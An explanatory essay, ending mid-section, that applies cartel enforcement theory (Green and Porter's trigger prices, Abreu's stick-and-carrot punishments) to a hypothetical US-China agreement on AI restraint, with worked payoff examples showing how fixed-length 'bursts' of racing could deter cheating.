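# Temporary AI races as punishment for breaking an agreement on AI restraint

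## What problem would a temporary AI race solve?

A temporary AI race is a possible punishment for breaking an agreement on AI restraint. Two rival powers, say the United States and China, agree to keep AI development below a certain limit. If evidence later suggests that one of them is cheating, both develop AI at full speed for a period agreed in advance, then return to the limit. This temporary race is called a burst. A power that expects cheating to set off a burst has a reason not to cheat, since it would lose the benefits of restraint for as long as the burst lasts.

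The idea comes from the economics of cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. No court will enforce such an agreement, and members cannot see exactly how much the others sell. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explained how a cartel can still police itself by using temporary price wars as punishment. A temporary AI race would apply the same theory, but no published work appears to propose a race of fixed length as the penalty for breaking an AI agreement.

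Agreements to slow AI became a mainstream subject in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments track down almost all AI chips, move them to data centres that both may audit, and in the mid-2030s pause at about the level of the best human minds. Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. They explained, in the text reprinted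 in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities now, with global coordination as the last of three steps. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation to slow that growth, rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and repeated the call for coordination with China.

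### An agreement with no court above it

No court can enforce an agreement between two AI superpowers as it would a contract between firms, so the agreement lasts only while each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. A power that develops AI in secret while its rival holds back may gain a lead that the rival cannot make up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model in which the first side to defect restarts the race with a head start. In this model, the agreement is more stable when the head start adds less to the defector's chance of winning and when the agreement does more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

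In a simple example with invented numbers, two powers each choose every six months between restraint (keeping to the agreed limit) and racing (developing at full speed). At the end of each period, both see whether there has been an alarm, which is a public signal that suggests cheating.

| What the two powers do | Payoff for the period | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 each | 0.1 |
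| One races in secret | 3 for the cheat, −1 for its victim | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0 each | not needed |

The payoffs come from Wolitzky's (2024) *Lectures 5–6*, part of a graduate course at MIT, where they apply to two partners who can each work or shirk. Nobody knows the true values for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pause between two AI powers, has payoffs in the same order (3.2 for racing alone, 2.5 for joint restraint, 1.0 for a contested race). Its main stakes are also illustrative, because there is no evidence to estimate them from.

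Suppose first that the powers make this choice only once. If its rival restrains, a power gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If its rival races, it gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 0, although both could have had 2. Mutual racing is therefore the one-shot equilibrium of this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from the prisoner's dilemma in modelling the contest between the United States and China.

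But the powers face this choice again every six months, so they are in a repeated game, where each can respond to what the other did before. How much a future response matters to a player depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight the player gives to the next period relative to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will end. In the example δ is 0.9, so a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 if it comes one period later and 1.62 if it comes two periods later.

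Now let each power see exactly what the other does, a condition economists call perfect monitoring. Both could then adopt a grim trigger: restrain as long as the other has always restrained, and after any breach race for ever. Lasting restraint is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) = 20.

A power that cheats gets 3 in the first period and 0 in every later period, so it gains one point today and gives up eighteen in the future. With these payoffs, the grim trigger deters cheating whenever δ is at least one third. More generally, Manea (2016) proves in *Repeated Games* that the threat of permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium, if they are patient enough.

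Patience in this sense depends partly on politics. Astral Codex Ten lists agreements that broke down, including the nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". If an AI agreement lasted two years on average, or four periods, it would have about a one in four chance of ending each period, and δ could not exceed 0.75 even for a power that cared about the future as much as the present. Restraint would still be worth 8, against 3 for breaking the agreement, so even a fragile agreement can hold under perfect monitoring.

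Repeated play makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If two powers each expect the other to race in every period, both will race, and neither can gain by stopping alone. Root's paper even lists repeated play among the factors that sharpen competition, alongside destabilising "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. By Wolitzky's conditions for cooperation, an agreement would need players who care enough about the future, enough information to tie rewards and punishments to conduct, and punishments that the players would actually carry out.

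### What a false alarm does

The greatest weakness of an AI agreement is that its members cannot reliably tell whether someone has cheated. Unusual power use at a data centre might come from a forbidden training run or from ordinary commercial demand, and inspectors may misread what they find. Under such imperfect monitoring, the players see only a signal that is more likely after cheating than after compliance. In the example, an alarm sounds half the time when one power cheats and one time in ten when neither does.

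The grim trigger still deters under these conditions. If both powers restrain and treat any alarm as the end of the agreement, restraint is worth 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 10.5. Cheating once brings 3 now and leaves a 50% chance that the agreement survives, which comes to about 7.7. So neither power wants to cheat. (They do need more patience than before: the lowest δ at which the threat works rises from 0.33 to 0.59.)

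A false alarm occurs once in ten periods on average, or every five years, and the first one ends restraint permanently. Two powers that never cheat have about a 12% chance of getting through ten years without one. False alarms therefore reduce the value of the agreement from 20 to 10.5, even though neither power has broken it. Because the threat deters both powers from cheating, every alarm is false. The powers still can't ignore alarms, because cheating would then go unpunished.

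Wolitzky shows that the average payoff per period under a grim trigger falls towards zero as players become more patient, with δ approaching 1. A very patient player cares mostly about the distant future, by which time a false alarm has almost certainly started the endless race. In the example, the average is about 1.05 at δ = 0.9 and 0.18 at δ = 0.99.

### A punishment that ends

A power that cheats gains 1 in the current period and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.4. To deter cheating, an alarm must therefore lead to a loss of at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 for each power, counted from the period in which the alarm sounds. The grim trigger imposes a loss of about 9.5, nearly four times what is needed.

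Wolitzky describes two ways to avoid the excess punishment. The players can hold a public lottery after each alarm, in which they usually forgive but occasionally stop cooperating for good. Or they can stop cooperating after every alarm, but only for a limited time, which is the burst. If a burst reduces a player's payoff by exactly 2.5 and starts in one period in ten, the expected loss is 0.25 per period. Restraint then yields 1.75 per period instead of 2, and the whole agreement is worth 17.5, which recovers most of the value lost under the grim trigger.

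The remaining loss persists however patient the two powers are. As long as both always act alike, no scheme in the example can deliver more than 17.5. Only a better signal can raise this limit, because deterrence here works by destroying value that both powers would otherwise have enjoyed, and false alarms will always trigger some of that destruction.

In the example, a race has to punish both powers for what one of them did, because the alarm does not show who cheated. Wolitzky also considers a separate signal for each player. A player whose signal is bad then pays the other a fine (2.5 with the numbers used here), and cooperation continues uninterrupted. The fines cancel out on average, so nothing is lost, and players who refuse to pay face permanent defection. This weakens the case for bursts, because evidence of a secret data centre usually points to its owner, and where it does, penalizing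 that owner would do less damage than a race. A burst makes most sense where the signal leaves the culprit unclear or where the powers have no penalty they could expect the guilty side to accept.

### From cartels to AI

The parts of the cartel story correspond to the parts of an AI agreement as follows.

| Cartel | AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Limit on each firm's output | Limit on each power's AI development |
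| Secret extra sales | Secret development above the limit |
| Market price | Monitoring signal |
| Fall in price caused by weak demand | False alarm |
| Price war | Burst |
| Return to the output limits | Return to restraint |

The comparison is imperfect because output has a natural unit, such as tonnes or barrels, and a limit on AI development does not. IFP, a think tank that examined the employees' statement, called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many different policies. Two powers that disagree about what the limit is will also disagree about whether someone has crossed it.

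A market price is also public, so every firm sees the same figure and knows that the others see it. States, by contrast, get much of what they know about each other's AI projects from their own intelligence services. When each player has its own signal, which economists call private monitoring, cooperation is much harder to analyse, because one player may believe that a punishment is due while the other has noticed nothing. A temporary race with a fixed start and end needs a trigger that both sides can see, such as a finding by a joint inspection body.

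Existing models of AI competition include similar punishments, but not a race with an end date set in advance. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the threat behind a 36-month pause is a restart of the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share a growing risk of disaster, and one of its results relies on a grim trigger, in which both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed pace. The closest model to temporary retaliation is in *To regulate or not* (2019), which includes players who start by developing safely and then copy their opponent's move from the previous round. Their retaliation ends when the opponent returns to safe conduct, not on a fixed date. If two such players meet and one mistakes a safe move for an unsafe one, they can keep punishing each other in turn.

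A burst of racing would have to be both severe and credible. If it lowers the cheater's payoff by less than 2.5, cheating remains profitable. The threat of a burst is credible if the power that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. The threat is easily credible in the example, because a power that expects its rival to race gets 0 from racing and −1 from restraint, so it races too.

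With AI, the two demands conflict because a race may do far more damage than a price war. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses illustrative figures of a 10% chance of catastrophe if neither power races and 40% if both do. A risk like that makes the threat more frightening to a power considering cheating, but it also gives the injured power a reason to hold back when it sees signs of cheating, because it would face the same catastrophe. In the paper's model, the threat to restart the race is credible only if the remaining strategic prize outweighs the added cost of development and the added risk to everything else the country values. The powers could keep the threat credible by making the race shorter or milder, but it must remain harmful enough that a power wouldn't accept it in exchange for a lead.

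## How does a temporary price war hold a cartel together?

A temporary AI race used as punishment is modeled on the price war among cartel members, where the harm is only financial. At a cartel's high price, each member could earn more by secretly selling extra. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that enforcement consists mostly of detecting secret price cuts, because rivals will match a cut once they know about it, and the cut then stops being profitable.

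Secret price cuts are hard to detect because sellers can disguise them as better terms on something else, and buyers invent low offers to see whether other sellers will match them. The main clue is that the price-cutter gains customers. But customers also change suppliers for other reasons, so a firm has to decide how large a loss is suspicious. Stigler calculated how much a cheater could gain undetected in an industry with ten sellers and 100 large buyers, where a buyer stays with its usual supplier nine times in ten. A secret price-cutter could raise its sales by about 5% at the expense of each rival, or about 50% in all, before any of them inferred cheating. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29%.

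*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to show why cheating is hard to detect. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would suggest 15, may only be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 has good reason to think the die is unfair. A cartel that waits for more evidence can better tell cheating from bad luck, but the cheat profits in the meantime.

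Stigler said much less about punishment than about detection. Friedman (1971) specified a punishment in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If the price falls below the level that the agreed outputs would produce, every firm switches permanently to its Cournot output, the amount it would choose if it cared only about today's profit and took its rivals' outputs as given. These outputs are the one-shot equilibrium of the cartel's game, as mutual racing is in the AI example, so Friedman's punishment is a grim trigger.

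Demand in Friedman's model is certain, so a low price always proves that someone has cheated. Firms that care enough about the future never cheat, so the punishment never happens. Green and Porter noted that an economist looking at prices may then be unable to tell whether the firms are colluding.

### The trigger price

Green and Porter combined Stigler's uncertainty with Friedman's kind of punishment. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each knows only its own output and the market price. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, which no firm observes directly. A low price may therefore mean that a firm sold too much or that demand fell.

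The firms follow a simple rule:

1. Each firm produces its agreed share for as long as the market price stays at or above a chosen level, the trigger price.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, all firms produce their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price during that time.
3. They then go back to their agreed shares until the price next falls below the trigger.

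A firm that produces more than its share earns more today, but it also makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger and start a price war, which would hurt every firm. The agreed output is an equilibrium only if the gain from producing slightly more equals the added risk of a price war multiplied by the loss it would bring. If the gain were larger, every firm would overproduce, and if it were smaller, a firm would do better to produce less than its share.

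Suppose π(x) is a firm's expected profit in a normal period when it produces x, and F(x) is the chance that the price then falls below the trigger. If L is the loss from a price war, the condition is

π′(x) = F′(x) × L.

The loss L is the firm's expected profit from continued collusion minus its expected profit when a price war comes first. L grows with the length of the price war and with the gap between collusive and Cournot profits.

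Green and Porter give a numerical example of an industry whose firms check the price every week. The price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars, even though no firm has overproduced.

Green and Porter showed that a price that falls sharply, stays low for a while and then recovers can come from a cartel that is working as intended. Economists had usually explained this pattern by saying that the firms were trying to keep out a newcomer, or that their cartel had collapsed and later re-formed. Some concluded that governments had no need to act against cartels that kept collapsing. Two AI powers carrying out a burst might likewise seem to have abandoned their agreement when they were enforcing it.

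### The shortest burst that deters

The same reasoning shows how long a burst must last in the AI example, where each power has only two choices. Let T be the length of a burst in six-month periods, and let V be the value of the agreement to each power at the start of a period of restraint.

That period brings a payoff of 2. With probability 1 − p there is no alarm, and the next period starts with an agreement that is again worth V. With probability p there is an alarm, so the powers race for T periods, earn nothing, and then return to restraint. Therefore

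V = 2 + δ[(1 − p)V + pδᵀV],

and solving for V gives

V = 2/(1 − δ + δp(1 − δᵀ)).

A power that cheats once gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. It also raises the chance of an alarm from p to q. Each alarm costs the power δ(1 − δᵀ)V, because it has to wait T more periods before restraint resumes. Cheating therefore does not pay if

1 ≤ δ(q − p)(1 − δᵀ)V.

It is enough to check a single act of cheating, because in a game of this kind a power that cannot gain by breaking the rule once cannot gain by breaking it repeatedly. A power also cannot gain by holding back alone during the burst of racing.

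With δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Length of burst | Value of the agreement if both comply (V) | Expected loss from cheating once | Does a gain of 1 make cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 20.0 | 0 | Yes |
| One period (six months) | 18.3 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Two periods (one year) | 17.1 | 1.17 | No |
| Three periods (18 months) | 16.1 | 1.57 | No |
| Endless race | 10.5 | 3.79 | No |

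The shortest burst that deters cheating lasts two periods, or one year. A one-period burst is too short because a power that cheats gains 1 and expects to lose only 0.66.

A two-period burst is slightly harsher than necessary, since a power loses 2.9 from each alarm instead of the required 2.5. A public lottery that started the race after only 84% of alarms would remove the excess and raise the agreement's value to its maximum of 17.5.

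Even with a punishment this short, the powers race a sixth of the time, although neither has ever cheated. On average, they restrain themselves for ten periods before a false alarm, then race for two.

A longer burst of racing cannot make up for a very poor alarm. Each added period of racing lies further in the future, so it counts for less today, and the expected loss from cheating approaches a maximum. With these payoffs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, even an endless race won't deter cheating if q, the chance that the alarm sounds after cheating, is below about 0.21.

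### A looser limit or a rarer alarm

The calculation takes the agreed limit and the alarm as given, but a cartel can choose its output and its trigger price as well as the length of its price wars. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, worked out which choices maximise the cartel's expected profit. The best output is larger than the output that would maximise the firms' joint profit in any single period. By giving up some profit in normal times, the firms reduce the temptation to cheat, so they need fewer or shorter price wars. More random variation in demand or a larger number of firms never lowers the best output and may raise it. As the number of firms grows without limit, the best output reaches the Cournot level.

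Stigler had made a similar point informally: a cartel that detects cheating slowly should set its price only a little above the competitive one.

A less ambitious AI agreement could be worth more for the same reason. Suppose a looser limit lowered the payoff from joint restraint from 2 to 1.9 but cut the gain from cheating from 1 to 0.5. One period of racing would then be enough to deter cheating, because cheating would bring an expected loss of 0.63. The agreement would be worth 17.4 instead of 17.1, and the powers would race in one period out of eleven instead of one out of six.

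Porter also found that it is often best to make the price war endless, according to a passage by the economist David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). This seems to count against short punishments, but in the AI example an endless race is by far the worst of the punishments that work. The results differ because the example keeps the alarm fixed, while Porter's cartel can lower its trigger price. A lower trigger price makes price wars rarer, so the firms can tolerate longer ones.

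Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped the requirement that a price war last a fixed time at Cournot output. They proved that a cartel whose members all act alike can do as well as possible with only two levels of output. For each level there is a set of prices after which the firms keep to it, and any other price makes them switch. Pearce explained why a cartel should not punish a wide range of prices mildly. A wider range generally does a poorer job of separating good conduct from bad, so more of the punishment is wasted. (The output in the punishment phase can also be higher than Cournot output, which makes the price war harsher.)

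The same effect appears in the AI example if the powers count only very strong evidence, so that an alarm sounds in 1% of periods without cheating and 20% of periods with it. They would miss more cheating, but an alarm would be 20 times as likely after cheating as after compliance, instead of five times. The shortest burst of racing that deters cheating would lengthen from two periods to four, while false alarms would come once in 50 years on average instead of once in five. The agreement would be worth 19.4, or 18.3 if the threatened punishment were an endless race. Both values are higher than under the original alarm with a one-year burst.

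So the theory favours making false alarms rare, even if the bursts of racing that follow an alarm have to be longer. The powers could also vary the length of the bursts. Green and Porter mention that a cartel might fight for longer when the price falls further below the trigger. But a two-year AI race might be far more than twice as dangerous as a one-year race, and the case for rare, long bursts would then be weaker than it looks from these numbers.

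### Punishing the innocent

In Green and Porter's model, firms punish one another with a price war when the price falls below the trigger, even though they all know that nobody overproduced. Each firm knows its rivals' costs and profits, so it can work out that none of them gains by overproducing and conclude that weak demand lowered the price.

Green and Porter give two reasons why the firms don't ignore the low price. First, once a firm's rivals produce at the Cournot level, its own best choice is to do the same, so no firm can avoid the price war by itself. Second, the firms understand that without price wars, each would gain by producing more than its share in normal periods.

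Car insurance deductibles work in a similar way. A driver may have to pay the first $500 of any claim, even when the insurer has no reason to suspect carelessness, because a driver who never paid anything would have less incentive to be careful. But a court will enforce the insurance contract, while a cartel's members can rely only on their expectations about one another.

This makes Green and Porter's answer weaker than it first appears. Both powers would gain by holding back together during a burst, though neither would want to hold back alone. After a false alarm in the AI example, the agreement is worth 13.8 to each power if they go through with the two-period burst and resume restraint a year later, compared with 17.1 if they cancel the burst.

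The need to deter future cheating does not fully explain why the powers would go through with a burst either. If they cancelled every burst, a power could gain by cheating. If they cancelled only one and carried out all the rest, deterrence would survive, but the next false alarm would give them the same reason to cancel again, and a power considering cheating could foresee this. The punishment therefore holds only if the powers expect one cancellation to lead to others. Green and Porter's model assumes expectations that keep the rule in force, without explaining how the firms come to hold them. Farrell and Maskin (1989) object more generally that a threat to hurt the innocent along with the guilty may be implausible if the players can renegotiate.

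A written agreement would help create the right expectations. Green and Porter think firms could in principle arrive at their rule without discussing it, but the rule is complicated enough that they assume an explicit agreement. Two AI powers could likewise write down what counts as an alarm and how long the burst of racing lasts, so that each would expect the other to race after an alarm.

States would also be less certain that nobody has cheated, because they know less about each other's aims and costs than the firms in the model do. Suppose a state believes there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating in a given period. With the alarm rates of the example, an alarm should raise that estimate to about 21%. The alarm would still be false about four times in five, but a government ordering a burst would have some evidence against its rival. Some bursts would then begin after real cheating,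 with the cheat already ahead, which does not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

### Lower prices without a punishment

A cartel's price can fall without the fall being a punishment. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, developed a rival theory in which firms know the state of demand before they choose their prices or outputs, and learn afterwards what every other firm chose. The other firms would therefore discover any cheating and return to competition permanently. This threat deters all cheating, so the punishment never takes place.

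The cartel's price can still fall, because the temptation to cheat changes with demand. A firm's gain from undercutting its rivals depends on current demand, while its later loss depends on average future demand, which in this model is the same whether or not there is a boom now. Cheating is therefore most tempting when demand is high, so the cartel lowers its price in a boom to make cheating less profitable.

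Suppose two firms have equal sales, and either could take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. Cheating would double a firm's profit, so the gain equals what the firm already earns. If the punishment would cost a cheating firm 15, both firms can charge the monopoly price without either gaining from cheating, as long as each earns no more than 15. In a boom, when each could earn 20 at the monopoly price, they must lower the price until each earns 15.

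As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to cement prices, which moved strongly against the business cycle, and to price wars that occurred when demand was high, in the car industry in the 1950s and among American railways in the 1880s. Green and Porter think their own theory fits the same railways well. In their theory, a price war follows unexpectedly weak demand and lasts for a set time, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's, prices stay low for as long as demand is strong.

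An AI agreement could face a similar problem after a technical breakthrough, when secret development might give a power an unusually large lead. In the example, a two-period burst deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is at most 1.17. If both powers could see that the gain had risen above this, they could relax the limit until it fell back. AI development would then speed up without any cheating or alarm, and an outside observer could mistake the change for a burst.

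### Four conditions and how AI meets them

Green and Porter expected their theory to apply only to industries with four features, and called these assumptions "quite restrictive". AI development has one of these features, partly has another, and lacks the other two.

The signal must be noisy, meaning it does not reveal exactly what each firm has done. If it did, firms that wanted to comply would never set off a price war. AI development meets this condition, since even Plan A's chip counts and audits would reduce the noise without removing it.

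The firms must agree on whether a price war is under way, so all relevant information except each firm's own output must be public. AI development meets this condition only partly, because developers can keep their most capable systems to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh study the case where new capabilities become visible only after a delay. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

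Output must be the only thing the firms can change. They cannot make their products different or divide the market by region, so they cannot punish one firm without punishing all. AI powers can single out a rival, with sanctions or limits on chip exports, for example. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for sustaining US-Chinese cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. If there are only two powers, an innocent one also knows that the other is responsible for any cheating, although it may be unable to prove this to anyone else.

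The industry must also be stable over time, so that firms can form accurate expectations and face the same choice after a price war as before it. This is the condition that AI development most clearly fails. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the computing power available for AI doubles every six months even while both powers keep to a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability can rise or stand still but never fall, so racing can permanently raise the frontier, the capability of the most advanced AI system. Unlike a cartel, which can restore its old price when a price war ends, two powers cannot undo the progress they made during a burst. The formula for V assumes that restraint is worth the same after a burst as before it, which may not be true for AI.

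## Can one short, harsh punishment replace a long one?

Two AI powers cannot undo the progress they make during a burst, so they have a reason to keep each burst short. In Green and Porter's price wars, however, firms only return to Cournot output. This hurts each firm moderately, so a price war has to last some time before the harm outweighs the gain from cheating.

*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu 1986) finds the harshest punishment that a cartel can credibly threaten if all its members always act alike. The firms flood the market for one period, possibly selling at a loss, and then return to collusion. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment.

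Flooding the market is not a one-shot equilibrium, because each firm would earn more that day by cutting its own output while the others flood. It floods anyway because holding back sets off another period of flooding, while taking part lets it return to collusion immediately afterward. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (yyasuda, 2005) quotes Abreu's explanation that the two phases, flooding (the stick) and collusion (the carrot), depend on each other. The carrot is the most profitable collusion that the stick can sustain, and a better carrot makes firms willing to endure a harsher stick.

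### Punishing those who refuse to punish

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) extended the idea to repeated games in general. A penal code gives each player a punishment path, a sequence of actions for everyone that starts whenever that player breaks the rules. The path is the same whether the player cheated on the agreement or refused to carry out a punishment. A player who refuses its own punishment goes back to the start of it. Two powers therefore need only three plans, one for the agreement and one for punishing each power.

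Abreu proved that more complicated threats add nothing. Ray (2006) explains the proof in *Repeated Games*. Each player has a worst punishment that the others could credibly impose, and if it does not deter a breach, no milder one will. Players who discount the future therefore don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime". This holds when everyone sees every action, but if false alarms can set off a punishment, unnecessary severity does harm.

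A stick and carrot must satisfy two conditions, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* derives for a cartel. Let c be a player's payoff for one period of the agreement, d its payoff from cheating, s its payoff from carrying out the stick, and e its payoff from refusing to. If the stick lasts one period, the conditions are:

- Against cheating: d − c ≤ δ(c − s)
- Against refusing the stick: e − s ≤ δ(c − s)

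The right-hand side is the same in both because a player that either cheats or refuses the stick today gets the stick next period instead of the agreement.

### A harsher action for the AI example

The AI example does not yet include a punishment harsher than an endless race, because a power that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races too. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, make the same point about another prisoner's dilemma, where endless mutual defection is already the harshest credible punishment. The two powers can punish each other more severely only if they have some other way to do harm.

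Suppose the powers can also take a harsher joint action that gives each of them −2 for a period, and that each sees exactly what the other does (perfect monitoring). A power that backs out of the harsher action while its rival goes ahead gets −1. Cheating on the agreement still gains a power 1 today, and the question is how patient the powers must be for each punishment to deter it.

If the punishment is one period of racing, the cheater gets 0 next period instead of 2. Cheating brings no net gain if 1 ≤ 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

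Under **endless racing**, the cheat loses 2 in every later period, for a discounted total of 2δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 only if 1 − δ ≤ 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/3.

If the punishment lasts one harsh period, a power that cheats gets −2 next period instead of 2, a loss of 4. Cheating gains it 1 now, so it has no net gain from cheating if 1 ≤ 4δ, which means δ must be at least 1/4. The powers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A power that complies gets −2 now and 2 next period. One that refuses gets −1 now and −2 next period, because the punishment starts again. Refusing therefore gains 1 and loses 4δ, so δ must again be at least 1/4 to deter it.

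| Punishment for cheating | Loss to the cheat | Lowest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| One period of racing | 2δ | 0.50 |
| Two periods of racing | 2δ + 2δ² | 0.37 |
| Endless racing | 2δ/(1 − δ) | 0.33 |
| One harsh period | 4δ | 0.25 |

If the powers discount the future only because the agreement may collapse, a δ of 1/2 means that they expect it to last a year on average. A δ of 1/3 means nine months, and a δ of 1/4 means eight. So the harsh period can sustain an agreement that is slightly too fragile for any amount of racing to sustain.

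An even harsher stick would not help. If it gave a power −3 and backing out still gave −1, the power would gain 2 by refusing it, and the lowest δ would rise to 0.4. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2009) proves that, for a broad class of cartels, the best one-period stick is the one that players are exactly as tempted to refuse as they are to cheat on the agreement. In the AI example, the stick of −2 meets this condition, because a power would gain 1 by refusing it and 1 by cheating.

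Getting the parties to carry out a short, harsh punishment is often harder than deterring them from cheating. Ray gives an example from Abreu's 1988 paper in which two firms earn 10 each by colluding, 7 each at the one-shot equilibrium and −15 each if both flood the market. A firm gains 5 by cheating on the agreement but 15 by refusing to flood the market. The threat of one period of flooding would deter cheating at a δ of only 0.2, but the firms carry it out only if δ is at least 0.6. That is only slightly below the 0.625 needed when the punishment is a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium.

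In the same example, the firms can do better by treating the guilty firm differently from the innocent one. The guilty firm keeps its output low forever while the other floods the market, so the guilty firm earns nothing and the other still earns 7. This works when δ is at least 8/15, or about 0.53. The equivalent for AI would be to hold the cheat to the limit while its victim developed freely. The powers would have to agree on who had cheated. This punishment is also endless, so the most effective threat is not always short.

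### Severity and patience

At the running example's δ of 0.9, all four punishments in the table deter cheating, but a cheat loses much less from one harsh period (3.6) than from an endless race (18). The harsh period is the more severe of the two only if δ is below 1/2, because a more patient power gives more weight to the restraint that follows the harsh period.

Patient powers could make the stick longer. At δ = 0.9, seven harsh periods in a row would be worse for a power than an endless race. The powers would carry out as many as 13, or six and a half years, before the carrot became too distant to make them comply. But they do not need a punishment that severe to outweigh a gain of 1. For them, the attraction of the harsh action is that it could replace a longer race.

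With the original alarm, which sounds in 10% of periods without cheating and 50% of periods with it, the shortest burst of ordinary racing that deters lasts a year. One harsh period deters in six months, provided each power can see whether the other carries it out. If V is again the value of the agreement,

V = 2 + δ[(1 − p)V + p(−2 + δV)],

which gives V = 16.7. The expected loss from cheating once is 1.32, more than the gain of 1.

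This punishment is half as long as the ordinary burst, but the agreement is worth slightly less than the 17.1 it is worth with a year of racing. The harsh period is more severe than necessary, and the powers suffer the excess harm at every false alarm. A six-month punishment that gave each power a payoff of about −1.03 would be exactly severe enough, and the agreement would then be worth 17.5.

That is the same maximum as before, because Wolitzky's formula for the best average payoff per period, 2 − p/(q − p), does not include the severity of the punishment. With a yes-or-no alarm, a harsher punishment can be shorter, but it cannot raise this maximum.

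### Why harsher punishments allow stricter alarms

Evidence of cheating usually comes in degrees, and severity then matters more. The original alarm can be split into strong and weak evidence:

| Evidence | Chance if both comply | Chance if one cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 20% |
| Weak | 9% | 30% |
| Either | 10% | 50% |

The stricter alarm described earlier responds only to strong evidence. Weak evidence is only about three times as likely after cheating as after compliance, so for the same deterrent effect, punishing on weak evidence harms compliant powers about eight times as much as punishing on strong evidence. The powers should punish as heavily as they need to on strong evidence, and punish on weak evidence only if their worst punishment on strong evidence isn't enough to deter cheating.

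This is the reasoning behind the two-output cartel of Abreu and colleagues. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, describes the possible values of a symmetric agreement as a line from the worst equilibrium to the best. Staying at the best equilibrium after most evidence, and moving to the worst only after the most incriminating, works at least as well for the players as moving a little way down the line after slightly suspicious evidence. If the worst equilibrium is harsher, the best one can be better, because the players can ignore more of the doubtful cases. In later work, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti called this use of only the two extremes the "bang-bang" result and extended it to games in which the players do not all act alike.

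Wolitzky considers a signal with normally distributed noise. The best scheme is a tail test, in which the players punish only when the signal falls below a cutoff. Moving the cutoff further into the tail makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes one player's cheating less likely to push the signal below the cutoff. The punishment must therefore be heavier to deter cheating. If it is already as heavy as it can be, the players cannot move the cutoff any further.

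For AI, that ceiling might come from the calendar. Suppose the two powers refuse to accept any punishment longer than a year.

| Evidence that counts | Punishment | Expected loss from cheating once | Does it deter? | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak | One year of racing | 1.17 | Yes | 17.1 |
| Strong only | One year of racing | 0.64 | No | – |
| Strong only | Two years of racing | 1.14 | Yes | 19.4 |
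| Strong only | One year of the harsh action | 1.28 | Yes | 19.3 |

With ordinary racing, the one-year ceiling means the powers have to act on weak evidence as well as strong. The harsh action lets them act only on strong evidence without having to race for two years, and almost all the gain comes from requiring that stronger evidence.

In the scheme of Abreu and colleagues, unlike in a burst with a fixed end, the price also determines when the punishment ends, so the firms don't know in advance how long it will last. In the AI example, the powers lose nothing by fixing the end date, as long as they can adjust the severity of the punishment or use a lottery to avoid punishing too much.

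### What happens when punishments cannot be harsh enough

Abreu's 1986 model puts no limit on how much firms can lose in a price war. In reality a law may forbid very low prices, or investors may not tolerate large losses. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues studied what happens when such a limit, which they call a severity constraint, rules out the punishment firms would otherwise choose.

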